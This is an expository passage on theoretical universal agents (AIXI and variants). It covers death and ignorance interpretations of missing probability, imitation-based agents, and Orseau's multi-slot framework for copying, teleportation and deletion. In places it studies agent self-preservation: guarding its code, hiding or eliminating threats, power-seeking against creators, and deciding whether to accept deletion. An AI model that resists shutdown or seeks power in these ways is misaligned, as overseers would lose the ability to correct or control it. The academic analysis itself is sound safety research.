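The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have more difficulty because they can't use the box and watch for danger at the same time. Ring and Orseau expect that the goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also guards its code, since it must stay intelligent to learn anything, but survival alone isn't enough because it gains nothing unless it sees something new. They conclude that this agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It is the hardest of the four to fool, but it behaves as designed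 partly because it is designed to seek only information, which would not be enough for a doctor with a patient to treat.

### Missing probability as death

Martin and colleagues propose treating the probability missing from a semimeasure as the agent's chance of death, so an agent can also die without any change to its code. They prove that, for any agent that maximizes value, death in this sense is equivalent to a death state with a reward of 0. For example, if 1/5 of the probability is missing after some action, we can add an observation "dead" that has probability 1/5 at that point, carries a reward of 0 and then repeats forever. Every policy keeps the same value, because the added futures contribute only zeros. The agent therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though no one assigned it that reward.

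Whether a value of 0 is good or bad depends on the other rewards. Suppose AIMU has the usual two levers, A and B, and a lever C that immediately ends everything. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 5, B is worth 7 and C is worth 0, so AIMU avoids C. If every reward is reduced by 1, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, A is worth −5 and B is worth −3. C is still worth 0 because no rewards follow it, so AIMU pulls C.

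In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift doesn't change how policies rank, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 10. Lever C's value stays the same because no rewards follow it. Martin and colleagues prove in general that, with non-negative rewards, AIMU never takes an action that means certain death if another action has positive value. With negative rewards, it takes an action that means certain death whenever one is available. Designers who model death explicitly as a state can avoid this reversal by shifting that state's reward along with the rest, which makes C worth −10.

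Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reversal as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, and nobody would have to specify a prohibition that a clever agent might find a way around. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end its existence is a hard design problem.

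AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but can't learn this from its own death. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and AIXI also considers a safe environment that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9. If the two start with equal weight, the dangerous one has about 0.5% of their combined weight after 50 steps, although the chance of death at the next step is still 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that, for the Solomonoff prior and a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the path it takes.

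AIXI's estimate of its risk of death need not fall for actions it avoids. If it can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff, it never jumps, and surviving the safe action gives it no evidence about jumping. It can therefore become certain that it will go on living and still expect that a jump would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

Nine years later, Wyeth and Hutter reconsidered this interpretation, which Hutter had co-authored. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. One can equally see the missing probability as a defect in the agent's predictors. When a hypothesis stops predicting, the agent may just be unable to predict what comes next.

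To make this precise, Wyeth and Hutter use imprecise probability, which represents beliefs as a set of probability distributions. Their set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. Informally, each distribution divides the missing probability among the possible continuations in its own way. The agent then values a policy by its lowest expected utility over the set, a quantity called a Choquet integral.

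If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 at every step. The Choquet value then equals the ordinary recursive value, so the two interpretations lead to the same behaviour. They differ when the lowest possible reward isn't 0.

With rewards from −1 to 0, the worst continuation after lever C gives a reward of −1 forever, so C has a value of −10 and AIMU goes back to pulling B. Shifting all rewards does not change the pessimistic agent's choices, because the worst case shifts with them. Martin and colleagues' suicidal agent, and the safety device they hoped to build on it, therefore depend on interpreting the missing probability as death.

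The change can also make an agent more reckless. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Under the death interpretation, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3, so action 1 is better. The pessimistic agent instead assumes the worst continuation after the interaction ends, which still gives 1 per step because that is the lowest reward in this environment. This adds 2/3 to the value of always choosing action 2, for a total of 4/3, so the agent prefers the riskier action.

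Wyeth and Hutter show that, for suitable utilities, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below. This is not generally possible for the value under the death interpretation when there are negative rewards. They say this advantage does not directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better. Under the death interpretation, their general utility functions let designers assign any value to a finished history, so death need not be worth 0.

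### Reward or imitation

There are reasons besides delusion boxes to doubt that reward belongs in the definition of a universal agent. Decision theory allows far more utility functions than reward alone. Wyeth and Hutter observe that leading AI systems are now trained mainly by predicting the next token of text, though reinforcement learning still plays an important role. They also cite the argument that AIXI would seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it.

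In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) replaces reward altogether. He points out that people learn much of their behaviour from what others do and say, as when a child learns how to apologise and what counts as rude, often without explicit reward. Ortega's agent therefore uses a Solomonoff-style mixture over programs that generate both actions and observations. To act, it draws a program at random according to the current weights and takes the action that program would produce next.

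Such an agent could easily mistake its own choices for evidence. Suppose two programs start with equal weight. The first presses button 1 with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If the agent presses button 1 and treats this as an observation, the first program's weight rises to 0.9, although the agent has learned nothing about its environment. Ortega's rule is to update only on observations from the environment. Under this rule, the weights stay equal after the button press. If the lamp then flashes green, which the first program gave a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the first program's weight rises to 0.8. If the programs' probabilities of pressing button 1 are unchanged, the agent presses it next with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. AIXI does not need this rule because its environments assign no probabilities to actions.

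Ortega judges the agent by comparing its action with the one the world would have produced in its place. He proves that the total divergence between the two is finite in a setting where the agent sometimes observes the world's action and sometimes has to produce the action itself. For a deterministic target, the expected number of mismatches is also finite. AIXI has no guarantee this strong because, as in the password example, nobody shows it the right action.

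The imitator also has no built-in reason to use a delusion box, since it has no score to raise. But the theorem guarantees only that the imitator matches its target, so an agent that learns from a careless doctor will be careless. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about some proposed remedies, including imitation learning.

One argument for using reward is that the people who provide it need only recognize a good result. Hutter's chess player gets +1 for a win, and nobody has to demonstrate a winning game or describe one in terms of the agent's model. A discounted reward also guarantees that a best policy exists, and it puts all agents on one scale, which the Legg–Hutter measure requires to rank them.

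Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that maximising the expected sum of a reward signal captures everything we mean by goals and purposes, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. Researchers have since found axioms on preferences under which it is true, but Wyeth and Hutter note that such results typically assume a compact current state, which AIXI's environments need not have.

Ortega treats reward as one kind of observation among others, alongside demonstrations and language. He shows that his agent, which learns by imitation, can learn any computable behaviour, including reward maximisation. AIXI's policy is not computable, so Ortega's agent could learn at most an approximation to it. Faced with a 20-bit password that nobody knows, AIXI will search for it if the reward is worth the time. Ortega's guarantee covers the same search only if the world would have searched in the agent's place.

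## Why AIMU has no single definition once agents can be copied

AIMU maximises its expected future reward. Without copying, it is clear which rewards those are. But if the environment copies the agent, several future agents will share its memories and receive different observations and rewards, and AIMU's definition doesn't specify whose rewards to add up.

### Parfit's teletransporter

The same problem arises for people. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller who presses a button on Earth. A scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers the traveller's life and even has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some readers think the traveller has reached Mars, while others think he has died and someone exactly like him now lives there.

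In a second version, the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart. He will die on Earth within days, while the replica can expect to live another forty years. The two talk over an intercom. They are clearly two people, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself.

Parfit argues that the traveller should still regard his prospects as about as good as ordinary survival. He thinks what matters is "Relation R", which is psychological connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A man may remember little of his life twenty years ago and still be continuous with his younger self, because on each day in between he remembered much of the day before.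 Parfit counts any cause as the right kind, including a scanner and a radio signal.

Parfit's main argument uses a case of division. Surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both resulting people stand in Relation R to him. He can't be identical to both, because they are two different people. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. He concludes that identity is not what matters, because Relation R, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two later people.

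Parfit also thinks that some questions about identity are empty. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines operations that replace 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a person's cells with exact duplicates. It is hard to believe that the person survives up to some exact percentage and that replacing one more cell would produce someone else. No experiment could find such a borderline, because everyone who woke up would believe he was the original. Parfit concludes that we could know everything that happened without knowing whether to call the result the same person.

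### Identity as a way of planning

An artificial agent that might be copied has to choose its actions even if the question of identity has no answer. In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau therefore asks which future agents such an agent should plan to benefit. He proposes that an agent's identity "is defined by how it plans its future", and that how it plans its future is also defined by its identity.

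His conference slides, *The Multi-slot Framework*, turn this idea into a test. The test offers a rational agent a reward for an action that also has another consequence, such as moving its software to another machine. If the agent refuses, the consequence does not preserve its identity, because a different agent would receive the reward.

Orseau describes two extreme positions. A "contentist" agent locates its identity in its software and memory, and a "locationist" agent locates it in the hardware it runs on. The contentist position is close to Relation R with any cause. The locationist position resembles the view that a person survives only if enough of their brain does, except that Orseau's locations are fixed, while a brain can move.

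However, an agent can plan for someone else's benefit, as a parent does when saving money for a child. If an agent's value function includes a copy's rewards, this shows that those rewards matter to the agent, not that the two are the same agent. Orseau's mathematics is the same under either interpretation, but in Parfit's terms it formalises what matters in survival, which Parfit separates from identity.

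### Slots and copies

Orseau's companion paper, also from 2014, sets out the multi-slot framework. A slot is a numbered place that can hold one agent's program and memory, like a computer or a robot body. Slots are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, but only finitely many hold an agent at any time. Each time step has three stages:

1. Every agent outputs an action and updates its memory.
2. The environment copies agents between slots, making all the copies at once.
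3. The environment sends an observation to each occupied slot.

The copy set of slot i contains every slot that receives a copy of slot i's agent at stage 2. If the copy set of slot 1 is {1}, the agent stays in slot 1. If it is {1, 2}, the agent exists in both slots, and if it is {2}, the agent has moved to slot 2. An empty copy set deletes the agent. No slot can receive copies from two different slots, and any slot that receives no copy becomes empty.

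The environment receives each action with its slot number but has no access to the agents' memories. Each agent sees only its own history, not slot numbers, copy sets or other agents' actions.

For example, suppose an agent starts in slot 1 and plays with the two-button box. It presses button 1 first, then presses the same button after green and switches buttons after red.

| Step | Actions | Copy sets | Observations | Occupied slots |
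|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slot 1 presses 1 | Slot 1: {1, 2} | Red in slots 1 and 2 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Slots 1 and 2 press 0 | Slot 1: {1}; slot 2: {3} | Green in slot 1, red in slot 3 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | Slot 1 presses 0, slot 3 presses 1 | Slot 1: empty; slot 3: {3, 4} | Green in slots 3 and 4 | 3, 4 |

At step 2 both agents press 0, because they have the same policy and the same history, "1, red". They can't act differently until step 3, after one has seen green and the other red.

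We can trace the agent that ends up in slot 4 back through slots 3, 2 and 1. Every agent has exactly one path into the past, because no slot receives copies from two others. But an agent can have several paths forward, and the first agent has two descendants at the end of step 3. A third line ended when the environment deleted the agent in slot 1.

### Keeping the agents apart

Orseau allows only environments in which the agents cannot affect one another. The copies that the environment makes of an agent, and what those copies observe, may depend only on that agent's history and action and on the slot numbers involved. In the example, the agent in slot 1 cannot act at step 3 in a way that changes what the agents in slots 3 and 4 see.

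This restriction avoids the grain-of-truth problem. Otherwise, an agent's hypotheses would have to include any other agents that affect what it observes. AIXI considers only computable environments, and a world containing a second AIXI is not computable. Meulemans and colleagues say this condition is hard to satisfy for non-trivial sets of hypotheses, though they build on later work that satisfies it. Orseau doesn't need to satisfy it for the other agents, because none of them affects what an agent observes.

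The restriction also excludes some interesting cases. In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, for example, the traveller talks to his replica over an intercom, so what each hears depends on what the other says. The framework can represent the copying but not the conversation.

The copies' futures are still connected in one way, because a single program generates all of them. A program that gives the copies very different experiences will usually be longer, so AIXI will give it less weight.

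### Which observations are the agent's own?

AIMU's recursion requires a single next observation, but step 2 of the example produces two, green in slot 1 and red in slot 3, after the same history and action. Orseau notes that no single translation of AIMU into the new setting is obvious. He lists many futures that an agent could treat as its own, including the observations in

- slot 1 only;
- the slot the agent occupies now;
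- the slot whose number is the t-th prime, at step t;
- the slot of its first copy only;
- the slots of all its copies, perhaps with weights;
- the slots of whichever copies get the lowest reward;
- the slots of all agents with exactly the same history, even if they have no common ancestor;
- the slots of all agents that have at some time output the actions 11011.

Orseau calls all of these valid. The agent that follows the primes would count the observations in slot 2 after step 1, in slot 3 after step 2 and in slot 5, which is empty, after step 3. This agent is as well defined as the others, though its way of planning is absurd. Maximising expected reward doesn't rule it out, because the definitions differ in whose reward the agent maximises. Orseau works out three agents in detail, one that follows its copies and two that follow a slot.

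### The slot estimate and the copy weights

An agent that the environment has copied may not know which slot it is in. Orseau has it estimate the probability of being in slot i from its history h:

P(i | h) = μ(slot i holds h) / sum over j of μ(slot j holds h)

In an environment without chance, this divides the probability equally among all agents with the same history. After step 1 in the example, slots 1 and 2 both hold "1, red", so each gets probability 1/2. After step 2, the agent that saw green knows it is in slot 1.

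When copying is random, the formula gives more weight to outcomes with more copies. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the environment copies the agent into slots 1 and 2 or leaves it in slot 1 alone, and every agent sees red. Slot 1 holds this history with probability 1 and slot 2 holds it with probability 1/2, so the agent's estimated chances of being in slots 1 and 2 are 2/3 and 1/3. If the environment made a copy, the agent is equally likely to be in either slot, so it must put the chance that a copy was made at 2/3, twice its chance of being in slot 2. Seeing red is no evidence about the coin, so the increase from 1/2 to 2/3 comes entirely from counting agents.

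The agent also needs a weight for each of its next copies. Write μ(i→j | h, a) for the probability that the environment copies the agent from slot i to slot j after history h and action a. The weight is

W(i→j | h, a) = μ(i→j | h, a) / sum over k of μ(i→k | h, a)

In a deterministic environment, each copy's weight is 1 divided by the size of the copy set, so each of two copies has a weight of 1/2. Orseau introduces the weights because an unweighted sum over copies could be infinite. If the number of agents doubles at every step and each gets a reward of 1, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the agents' combined discounted reward grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per step.

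### The copy-centred agent

AIMUcpy counts the observations of all its copies. Its value function is AIMU's recursion with the slot estimate and the copy weights added. With a = π(h),

Vcpy(π, μ, h) = sum over i of P(i | h) · sum over j of W(i→j | h, a) · sum over o of μ(i→j, o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ · Vcpy(π, μ, hao) ]

The agent averages over the slots it might be in now, then the copies the environment will make from each slot, then what each copy will see. The term μ(i→j, o | h, a) is the probability that the environment copies the agent from slot i to slot j and shows the copy observation o. AIMUcpy follows the policy with the highest value at every history. Orseau calls it a contentist because all its direct copies start with the same memory and it counts them equally.

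### The slot-centred agents

The static agent, AIMUsta, counts only what happens in one slot, chosen in advance. Orseau compares the slot to a bank account whose balance the agent wants to maximise, while it ignores the balance of every other account. For slot i,

Vsta(i, π, μ, h) = sum over o of μ(i→i, o | h, a, in slot i since the start) · [ r(o) + γ · Vsta(i, π, μ, hao) ]

Under the condition "in slot i since the start", an agent that leaves the slot and later returns gets no credit for what it earns after returning. Orseau calls this arguable, but without the condition the agent would have to predict what other agents might do if they moved into its slot, which he regards as an open problem.

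Every copy of an AIMUsta agent counts rewards in the same slot, wherever the copy is. After step 1, an AIMUsta agent for slot 1 has a copy in slot 2 that expects the green light of step 2, because its formula treats it as always having been in slot 1. When the copy sees red in slot 3 instead, it can tell that it isn't in slot 1. All its actions then have a value of 0, so the tie-breaking rule alone determines what it does.

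The dynamic agent, AIMUdyn, first estimates which slot it is in and then counts future observations in that slot:

Vdyn(π, μ, h) = sum over i of P(i | h) · Vdyn(i, π, μ, h)

Vdyn(i, π, μ, h) = sum over o of μ(i→i, o | h, a) · [ r(o) + γ · Vdyn(i, π, μ, hao) ]

In slot 3 it would take up the interests of slot 3. Orseau calls both slot-centred agents locationists.

The three formulas give different values for the same policy and environment. The next table shows their values for the three-step example with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for green and 0 for red, and no reward after step 3.

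| Agent | Value at the start | Value after "1, red" |
|---|---|---|
| AIMUcpy | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| AIMUsta for slot 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| AIMUdyn | 0.9 | 0.5 |

After "1, red", AIMUcpy gives a weight of 1/2 each to the immediate green in slot 1 and the discounted green of the copies that pass through slot 3. AIMUsta counts only the green in slot 1. AIMUdyn assigns probability 1/2 to being in slot 2. The environment will move the agent out of slot 2, so rewards there add nothing to its value, which is only 0.5.

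Each agent has an AIXI version, which replaces μ with a weighted mixture of all computable multi-slot environments that keep agents apart. These versions are AIXIcpy, AIXIsta and AIXIdyn. For AIXIcpy,

Vcpy(π, ξ, h) = sum over ν of w(ν | h) · Vcpy(π, ν, h)

and the other two follow the same pattern. Ordinary AIXI can also act in a multi-slot environment without any change to its definition, because it builds up its history in the same way and never assumed a particular environment. None of these agents receives any information about slots or copies unless the environment puts it in an observation.

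### Why the estimated slot cannot be used later

Orseau does not let the agent carry its slot estimate into later steps, because its plans would then not be time-consistent. Suppose the agent is in slot 1 and knows that the environment will copy it into slots 1 and 2. If it carried the estimate forward, it could plan a separate future for each copy. But a copy knows only its history, not which slot its ancestor expected it to be in, so it may not act as planned.

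For example, suppose an agent in slot 1 can decline to be copied and get a reward of 0.5 at the next step. If it accepts, the environment immediately copies it into slots 1 and 2 and shows both copies a red lamp, which is worth nothing. At the next step, each copy presses a button for a final reward:

| | Reward in slot 1 | Reward in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Button 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Button 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

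A slot-centred agent that carried its estimate forward would plan to press button 0 in slot 1 and get 0.6, so it would accept. But the two copies have the same history and neither knows its slot. A dynamic slot-centred copy therefore values button 0 at (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3 and button 1 at (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. Both copies press button 1, and slot 1 gets 0.4, less than the 0.5 for declining. AIMUdyn predicts this and declines.

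Choosing the best whole policy and choosing the best action at each history produce the same agent for ordinary AIMU, but not for AIMUdyn. The policy "accept, then press 0" has the highest value at the start, 0.6, but AIMUdyn will not follow it after the copying. Orseau's definition therefore evaluates slot 1's rewards under the actions that the uncertain future agent will choose.

AIMUcpy is similarly limited because its copies must press the same button. It can expect at most 0.7, whereas planning a different button for each copy would give it an expected (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. It should therefore refuse to be copied if declining yields 0.75. This limit doesn't affect AIMUsta for slot 1, because both of its copies press 0 to benefit slot 1. It accepts copying and gets 0.6 in slot 1, while slot 2 gets nothing.

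### Other ways to weight the copies

Orseau says he chose equal weights for an agent's next copies "arbitrarily". Other weights can reverse the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent in slot 1 earns a reward of 0.7 per step if it stays alone. If it lets the environment copy it once, the agent in slot 1 will earn 0.5 per step and the agent in slot 2 will earn 1, forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying alone has a value of 7.

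| Weighting | Value of being copied | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, adding up to 1 | 7.5 | Yes |
| A weight of 1 for each copy | 15 | Yes |
| Only the copy with the lowest reward | 5 | No |
| 2/3 for slot 1 and 1/3 for slot 2 | 6.67 | No |

Giving each copy a weight of 1 works here because copying happens only once. It fails in general because the sum of rewards can be infinite unless discounting shrinks them faster than the number of copies grows. If agents double at every step, γ must be below 1/2, which would make the agent very short-sighted.

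Whether equal weights are reasonable depends on what they stand for. In Orseau's slides, the agent may either care equally about all its direct copies or predict that it will become one of them without knowing which. On the second interpretation, averaging is natural, as with any uncertain outcome. But Parfit would deny that the agent has anything to be uncertain about. In his view, if a man divides into two people, there could be a further fact that he wakes up as one of them only if persons were something like indivisible souls.

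If the agent simply cares about its copies, it is less clear why it should average their rewards. Under equal weights, a second copy with an equally good future leaves the average unchanged, and a copy with a good but slightly worse future lowers it. Parfit compares division to a drug that doubles a person's years of life, except that the extra years run at the same time as the original ones. This comparison suggests adding the copies' rewards, provided the sum stays finite.

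Under equal weighting, a copy's weight also depends on the order of copying. If the environment copies an agent into three slots at once, each copy has a weight of 1/3. If it instead makes two copies and then copies one of those again, the final three agents have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They keep these weights if their observations at that step differ. If all three have the same history, though, the slot estimate gives each a probability of 1/3 at the next step, so their weights become equal.

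The printed formula has a further problem when copying is random. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the environment moves the agent to slot 1 or to slot 2, so that exactly one agent always exists. Each destination has a copy weight of 1/2 and a probability of 1/2. The formula multiplies these to get 1/4 for each destination, or 1/2 in total, so the agent would count only half of its next reward even though it is certain to receive all of it. Setting the weights after the coin has landed, as 1 divided by the number of copies actually made, avoids this problem. The two methods agree in environments without chance, so the problem does not affect Orseau's teleportation experiments, which involve no chance.

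### An environment that contains all the others

Since copies cannot interact, each one is effectively in a separate universe. Orseau uses this to construct a very simple environment that runs every ordinary environment in parallel. At step t, it copies the agent in each slot i into slots i and 2^(t−1) + i. The copy in slot i sees 0 and the other copy sees 1. The number of agents doubles at each step, so a single agent becomes more than a million after twenty steps.

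Orseau proves that for any deterministic single-agent environment q where every observation is 0 or 1, at every time t exactly one of the 2^t agents in the universal environment has a history that q would have produced.

The proof is by induction:

1. Before the first step, there is one agent with an empty history, which is consistent with every q.
2. Suppose that before step t exactly one agent, in slot i, has a history h consistent with q. It takes some action a.
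3. After h and a, q would output either 0 or 1. The universal environment produces one copy with the history ha0 and another with ha1, so exactly one of the two agrees with q.
4. Every other agent already had a history that contradicted q, and further observations cannot repair it. So exactly one agent after step t is consistent with q.

Suppose q would show the agent 1, then 0, then 1. The matching agent moves from slot 1 to slot 2, stays there at the next step, and then moves to slot 2 + 4 = 6. If q always outputs 0, the matching agent stays in slot 1 forever. If q is a game of chess encoded in bits, some agent will experience playing it.

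The theorem depends on the order of the stages. If agents received their observations before the environment copied them, both copies would have the same history, and a q that would have output the other bit would have no match.

Suppose that in this environment an observation of 1 is worth 1 and an observation of 0 is worth 0. AIMUcpy expects an average of 1/2 per step, or 5 in total at γ = 0.9. Both slot-centred agents expect 0, because the copy that stays in its slot always sees 0. But none of the three agents has a reason to prefer one action to another, since the observations do not depend on the actions.

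Orseau mentions a variant in which the action determines which copy sees which bit. If the copy that stays sees 1 whenever the agent presses button 1, the slot-centred agents will always press it. AIMUcpy remains indifferent, because one of its two copies sees 1 whichever button it presses.

The universal environment resembles one that flips a fair coin for every observation, but Bayes' rule changes their weights differently. The coin-flip environment gives each sequence of 20 observations a probability of about one in a million, so its weight falls by that factor relative to an environment that predicted the sequence correctly. In the universal environment, some agent is certain to see each sequence, so Orseau gives the agent's history a probability of 1 and concludes that this environment never loses weight. It can never be refuted, but it also predicts nothing, and he says this raises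 questions about what we can know about our world.

Hutter discusses a similar problem in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009). He argues that a theory on which everything exists is closer to "a theory of nothing", and that a complete theory must also specify where the observer is. In the universal environment, this means specifying one of 2^t slots, which takes t bits. If each of those bits halves the weight, as extra bits in a program do, the universal environment loses weight exactly as fast as the coin-flip environment.

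## Would the agents accept teleportation? The results for each

In *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, Orseau gives each agent the same choice at every step. Action 0 keeps the agent in its slot for a reward of R′, and action 1 teleports it for a reward of R, where R is positive and R′ is at least 0. He sets this choice in two environments and proves eight propositions about what the agents do. His "experiments" are thought experiments with proofs and did not require running a program.

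In the cut-and-paste environment, action 1 moves the agent from slot i to slot i + 1, so only one agent ever exists. In the other environment, which Orseau calls copy/paste/delayed-delete, action 1 leaves the agent in slot i and puts a copy in slot i + 1. The copy receives R. The original receives 0 and outputs one more action, which has no effect, before the environment deletes it. An agent that teleports at steps 1 and 2 ends up in slot 3. By then the environment has deleted the original in slot 1 and is about to delete the one in slot 2.

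| Agent | Cut and paste | Copy first, delete the original later |
|---|---|---|
| AIMUcpy | Teleports if R > R′ (Proposition 1) | Teleports only if R > R′(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) (Proposition 4) |
| AIMUdyn | Stays if R′ > 0 (Proposition 2) | Stays if R′ > 0 (Proposition 5) |
| AIMUsta for slot 1 | Stays, for the same reason | Stays, for the same reason |
| Ordinary AIXI | Takes the higher reward, after a suitable history (Proposition 3) | The same (Proposition 6) |
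| AIXIcpy, told that copying happens | No result | Acts exactly like AIMUcpy (Proposition 7) |
| AIXIsta, told that copying happens, with R = R′ | No result | Keeps to whatever policy it was forced to follow for long enough (Proposition 8) |

### Cut and paste

With γ = 0.9, R′ = 1 and R = 5, AIMUcpy assigns a value of 10 to staying forever and 50 to moving at every step, so it moves. Because only one copy exists at each step, that copy gets the full weight and the formula reduces to AIMU's. The rewards available later are the same in every slot, so the decision depends only on whether R is greater than R′.

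AIMUdyn stays, however large R is. Its history records how often it has moved, which determines the slot it occupies. If it takes action 1, it has no future in that slot, so its formula has nothing to sum and gives moving a value of 0. Staying has a value of at least R′. AIMUsta for slot 1 stays for the same reason. The two would differ after a forced move to slot 2, because AIMUdyn would then stay in slot 2, while AIMUsta could gain nothing more in any slot.

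To ordinary AIXI, this environment looks like a box that pays R′ for action 0 and R for action 1. Orseau sorts the programs that fit the history so far into two groups. Some will agree with this simple box whatever the agent does next, and the rest could still disagree with it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the programs that could disagree can promise at most 1/(1 − γ) for staying. AIXI therefore prefers to teleport whenever

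R > R′ + (weight of programs that could disagree / weight of programs that cannot) · 1/(1 − γ)

The rewards of 5 and 1 become 1 and 0.2 when scaled to fit between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the condition holds once the programs that could disagree have less than 8% of the weight of the others. A history that tests the heaviest of the programs that could disagree, one after another, brings this ratio below any positive limit.

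Proposition 3 guarantees that such a history exists, but AIXI may not produce it by its own choices. For example, under a dogmatic prior in favour of staying, AIXI would never teleport and so never find out what reward teleporting brings. Someone would have to force it to teleport, and the first unpunished teleportation would rule out the environment that punishes teleporting. In his slides, *The Multi-slot Framework*, Orseau leaves out the condition on the history and writes that AIXI teleports if and only if R > R′.

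### The price of a one-step overlap

In the second environment, AIMUcpy has two copies after each teleportation and gives each a weight of 1/2. Let W be the value of teleporting at every opportunity. Then

W = ½ · (0 + γ · 0) + ½ · (R + γ · W)

The first term belongs to the original, which gets 0 now and no observations after that. The second belongs to the copy in slot i + 1, which gets R and then faces the same choice again. Solving for W gives R/(2 − γ).

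Staying forever is worth R′/(1 − γ). Every situation in which the agent can choose offers the same future, so the best policy is either to teleport every time or never to do so. AIMUcpy accepts if and only if

R > R′ · (2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

The printed proof reaches this threshold but contains some slips. It attaches the weights of 1/2 to action 0 instead of action 1, gives R to the copy that stays, and puts the other copy in slot 2^(t−1) + i, as in the companion paper's universal environment. The equation for W above follows from the environment's own definition and gives the same threshold.

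At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 1.1/0.1 = 11 times R′, and at γ = 0.99 it is 101 times R′. With R′ = 1, R = 5 and γ = 0.9, staying is worth 10 and teleporting every time is worth only about 4.5. Teleporting once and then staying is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.45 × 10 = 7, which is also less than 10. So AIMUcpy accepts a reward of 5 for the first procedure and refuses it for the second, even though both leave one agent with the same memories in slot i + 1.

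The original's single step without reward explains only a small part of this. It halves the immediate reward, which alone would raise the threshold to 2R′. The rest comes from the weight of 1/2 that the original keeps after its deletion. The copy in slot i + 1 is soon the only agent left, but the calculation made before the copying still gives its whole future a weight of only 1/2. AIMUcpy values the offer exactly as AIMU would value a fair coin flip between R and death. A more patient agent requires a larger reward because it places more value on the future, half of which it would give up.

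The factor of 11 also depends on the reward lasting only a single step. If one teleportation instead took the agent to a slot that gave a reward of R at every later step, with no further copying, the value of teleporting would be ½ · R/(1 − γ), and AIMUcpy would accept for any R above 2R′.

AIMUcpy's contentist position is close to Parfit's, but it models his view imperfectly because it treats an overlap of one step as the loss of half its future. Parfit thought that an overlap of a few days hardly mattered to the traveller.

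AIMUdyn also refuses the second procedure, because the original slot gets a reward of 0 and then nothing. It refuses however large R is, but only because the original doesn't receive R. If the environment also gave R to the original before deleting it, AIMUdyn would value teleporting at R and staying at 10R′ (at γ = 0.9), so it would accept its own deletion for any R above 10R′.

The results also depend on Orseau's assumption that no reward is negative. Shifting every reward by the same amount can change an agent's choice, as it did for the suicidal agent that Martin and colleagues describe. If we subtract 5 from every reward in the example, staying is worth −40 to AIMUcpy and teleporting every time is worth about −4.5, so it accepts. AIMUdyn also accepts, because one step at −5 followed by deletion is better than −4 at every step forever.

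### Why AIXI does not expect deletion

In the second environment, ordinary AIXI again takes whichever action gives more reward, with no factor of 11. An agent that can choose whether to teleport can't be an original awaiting deletion, so its history contains only two kinds of step, action 0 followed by R′ and action 1 followed by R. The same histories occur in the cut-and-paste environment, and no later observation the agent could receive would distinguish the two environments, so the proof of Proposition 3 applies here too.

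Suppose AIXI has teleported ten times. Ten originals have each taken action 1, seen a 0 and disappeared, and the one remaining agent has received R ten times in a row. If teleporting were a coin flip between R and death, such a run would have a probability of 1/1,024. So if the agent ever suspected this, that hypothesis has lost weight by a factor of 1,024 relative to the hypothesis that teleporting always yields R.

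AIMUcpy, with exactly the same history, still values the eleventh teleportation as a coin flip. The two agents agree on everything either has observed, but AIMUcpy is defined to include the original's future in its sum. AIXI extrapolates from a single record, and only the survivor's record ever gets longer.

Orseau calls AIXI "optimistic" because of "a kind of 'anthropic effect'": the agent whose choice we ask about is always one that survived the earlier copying. He concludes that AIXI never expects to be deleted, but he proves only that, after a suitable history, it chooses the action with the higher reward. It isn't obvious that AIXI is making a mistake, and Orseau himself puts a question mark after "anthropic bias" in his slides. AIXI's prediction of R is correct for every agent that will be able to teleport again but wrong for the originals, and whether that matters depends on whether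 the originals' observations are part of the agent's future.

The claim that AIXI "never" expects deletion is also too strong. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will "live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An AIXI that has always stayed in its slot may still think that teleporting would probably kill it. It loses that expectation only after surviving many teleportations.

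Orseau's argument doesn't cover the originals. Each original outputs one more action between seeing the 0 and disappearing. The 0 has just refuted the hypothesis that teleporting is always rewarded, and Proposition 6 doesn't determine what AIXI expects at that point. The original now has the evidence that the survivor lacks, but the environment deletes the original before it can use that evidence.

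### Telling the learning agents about copies

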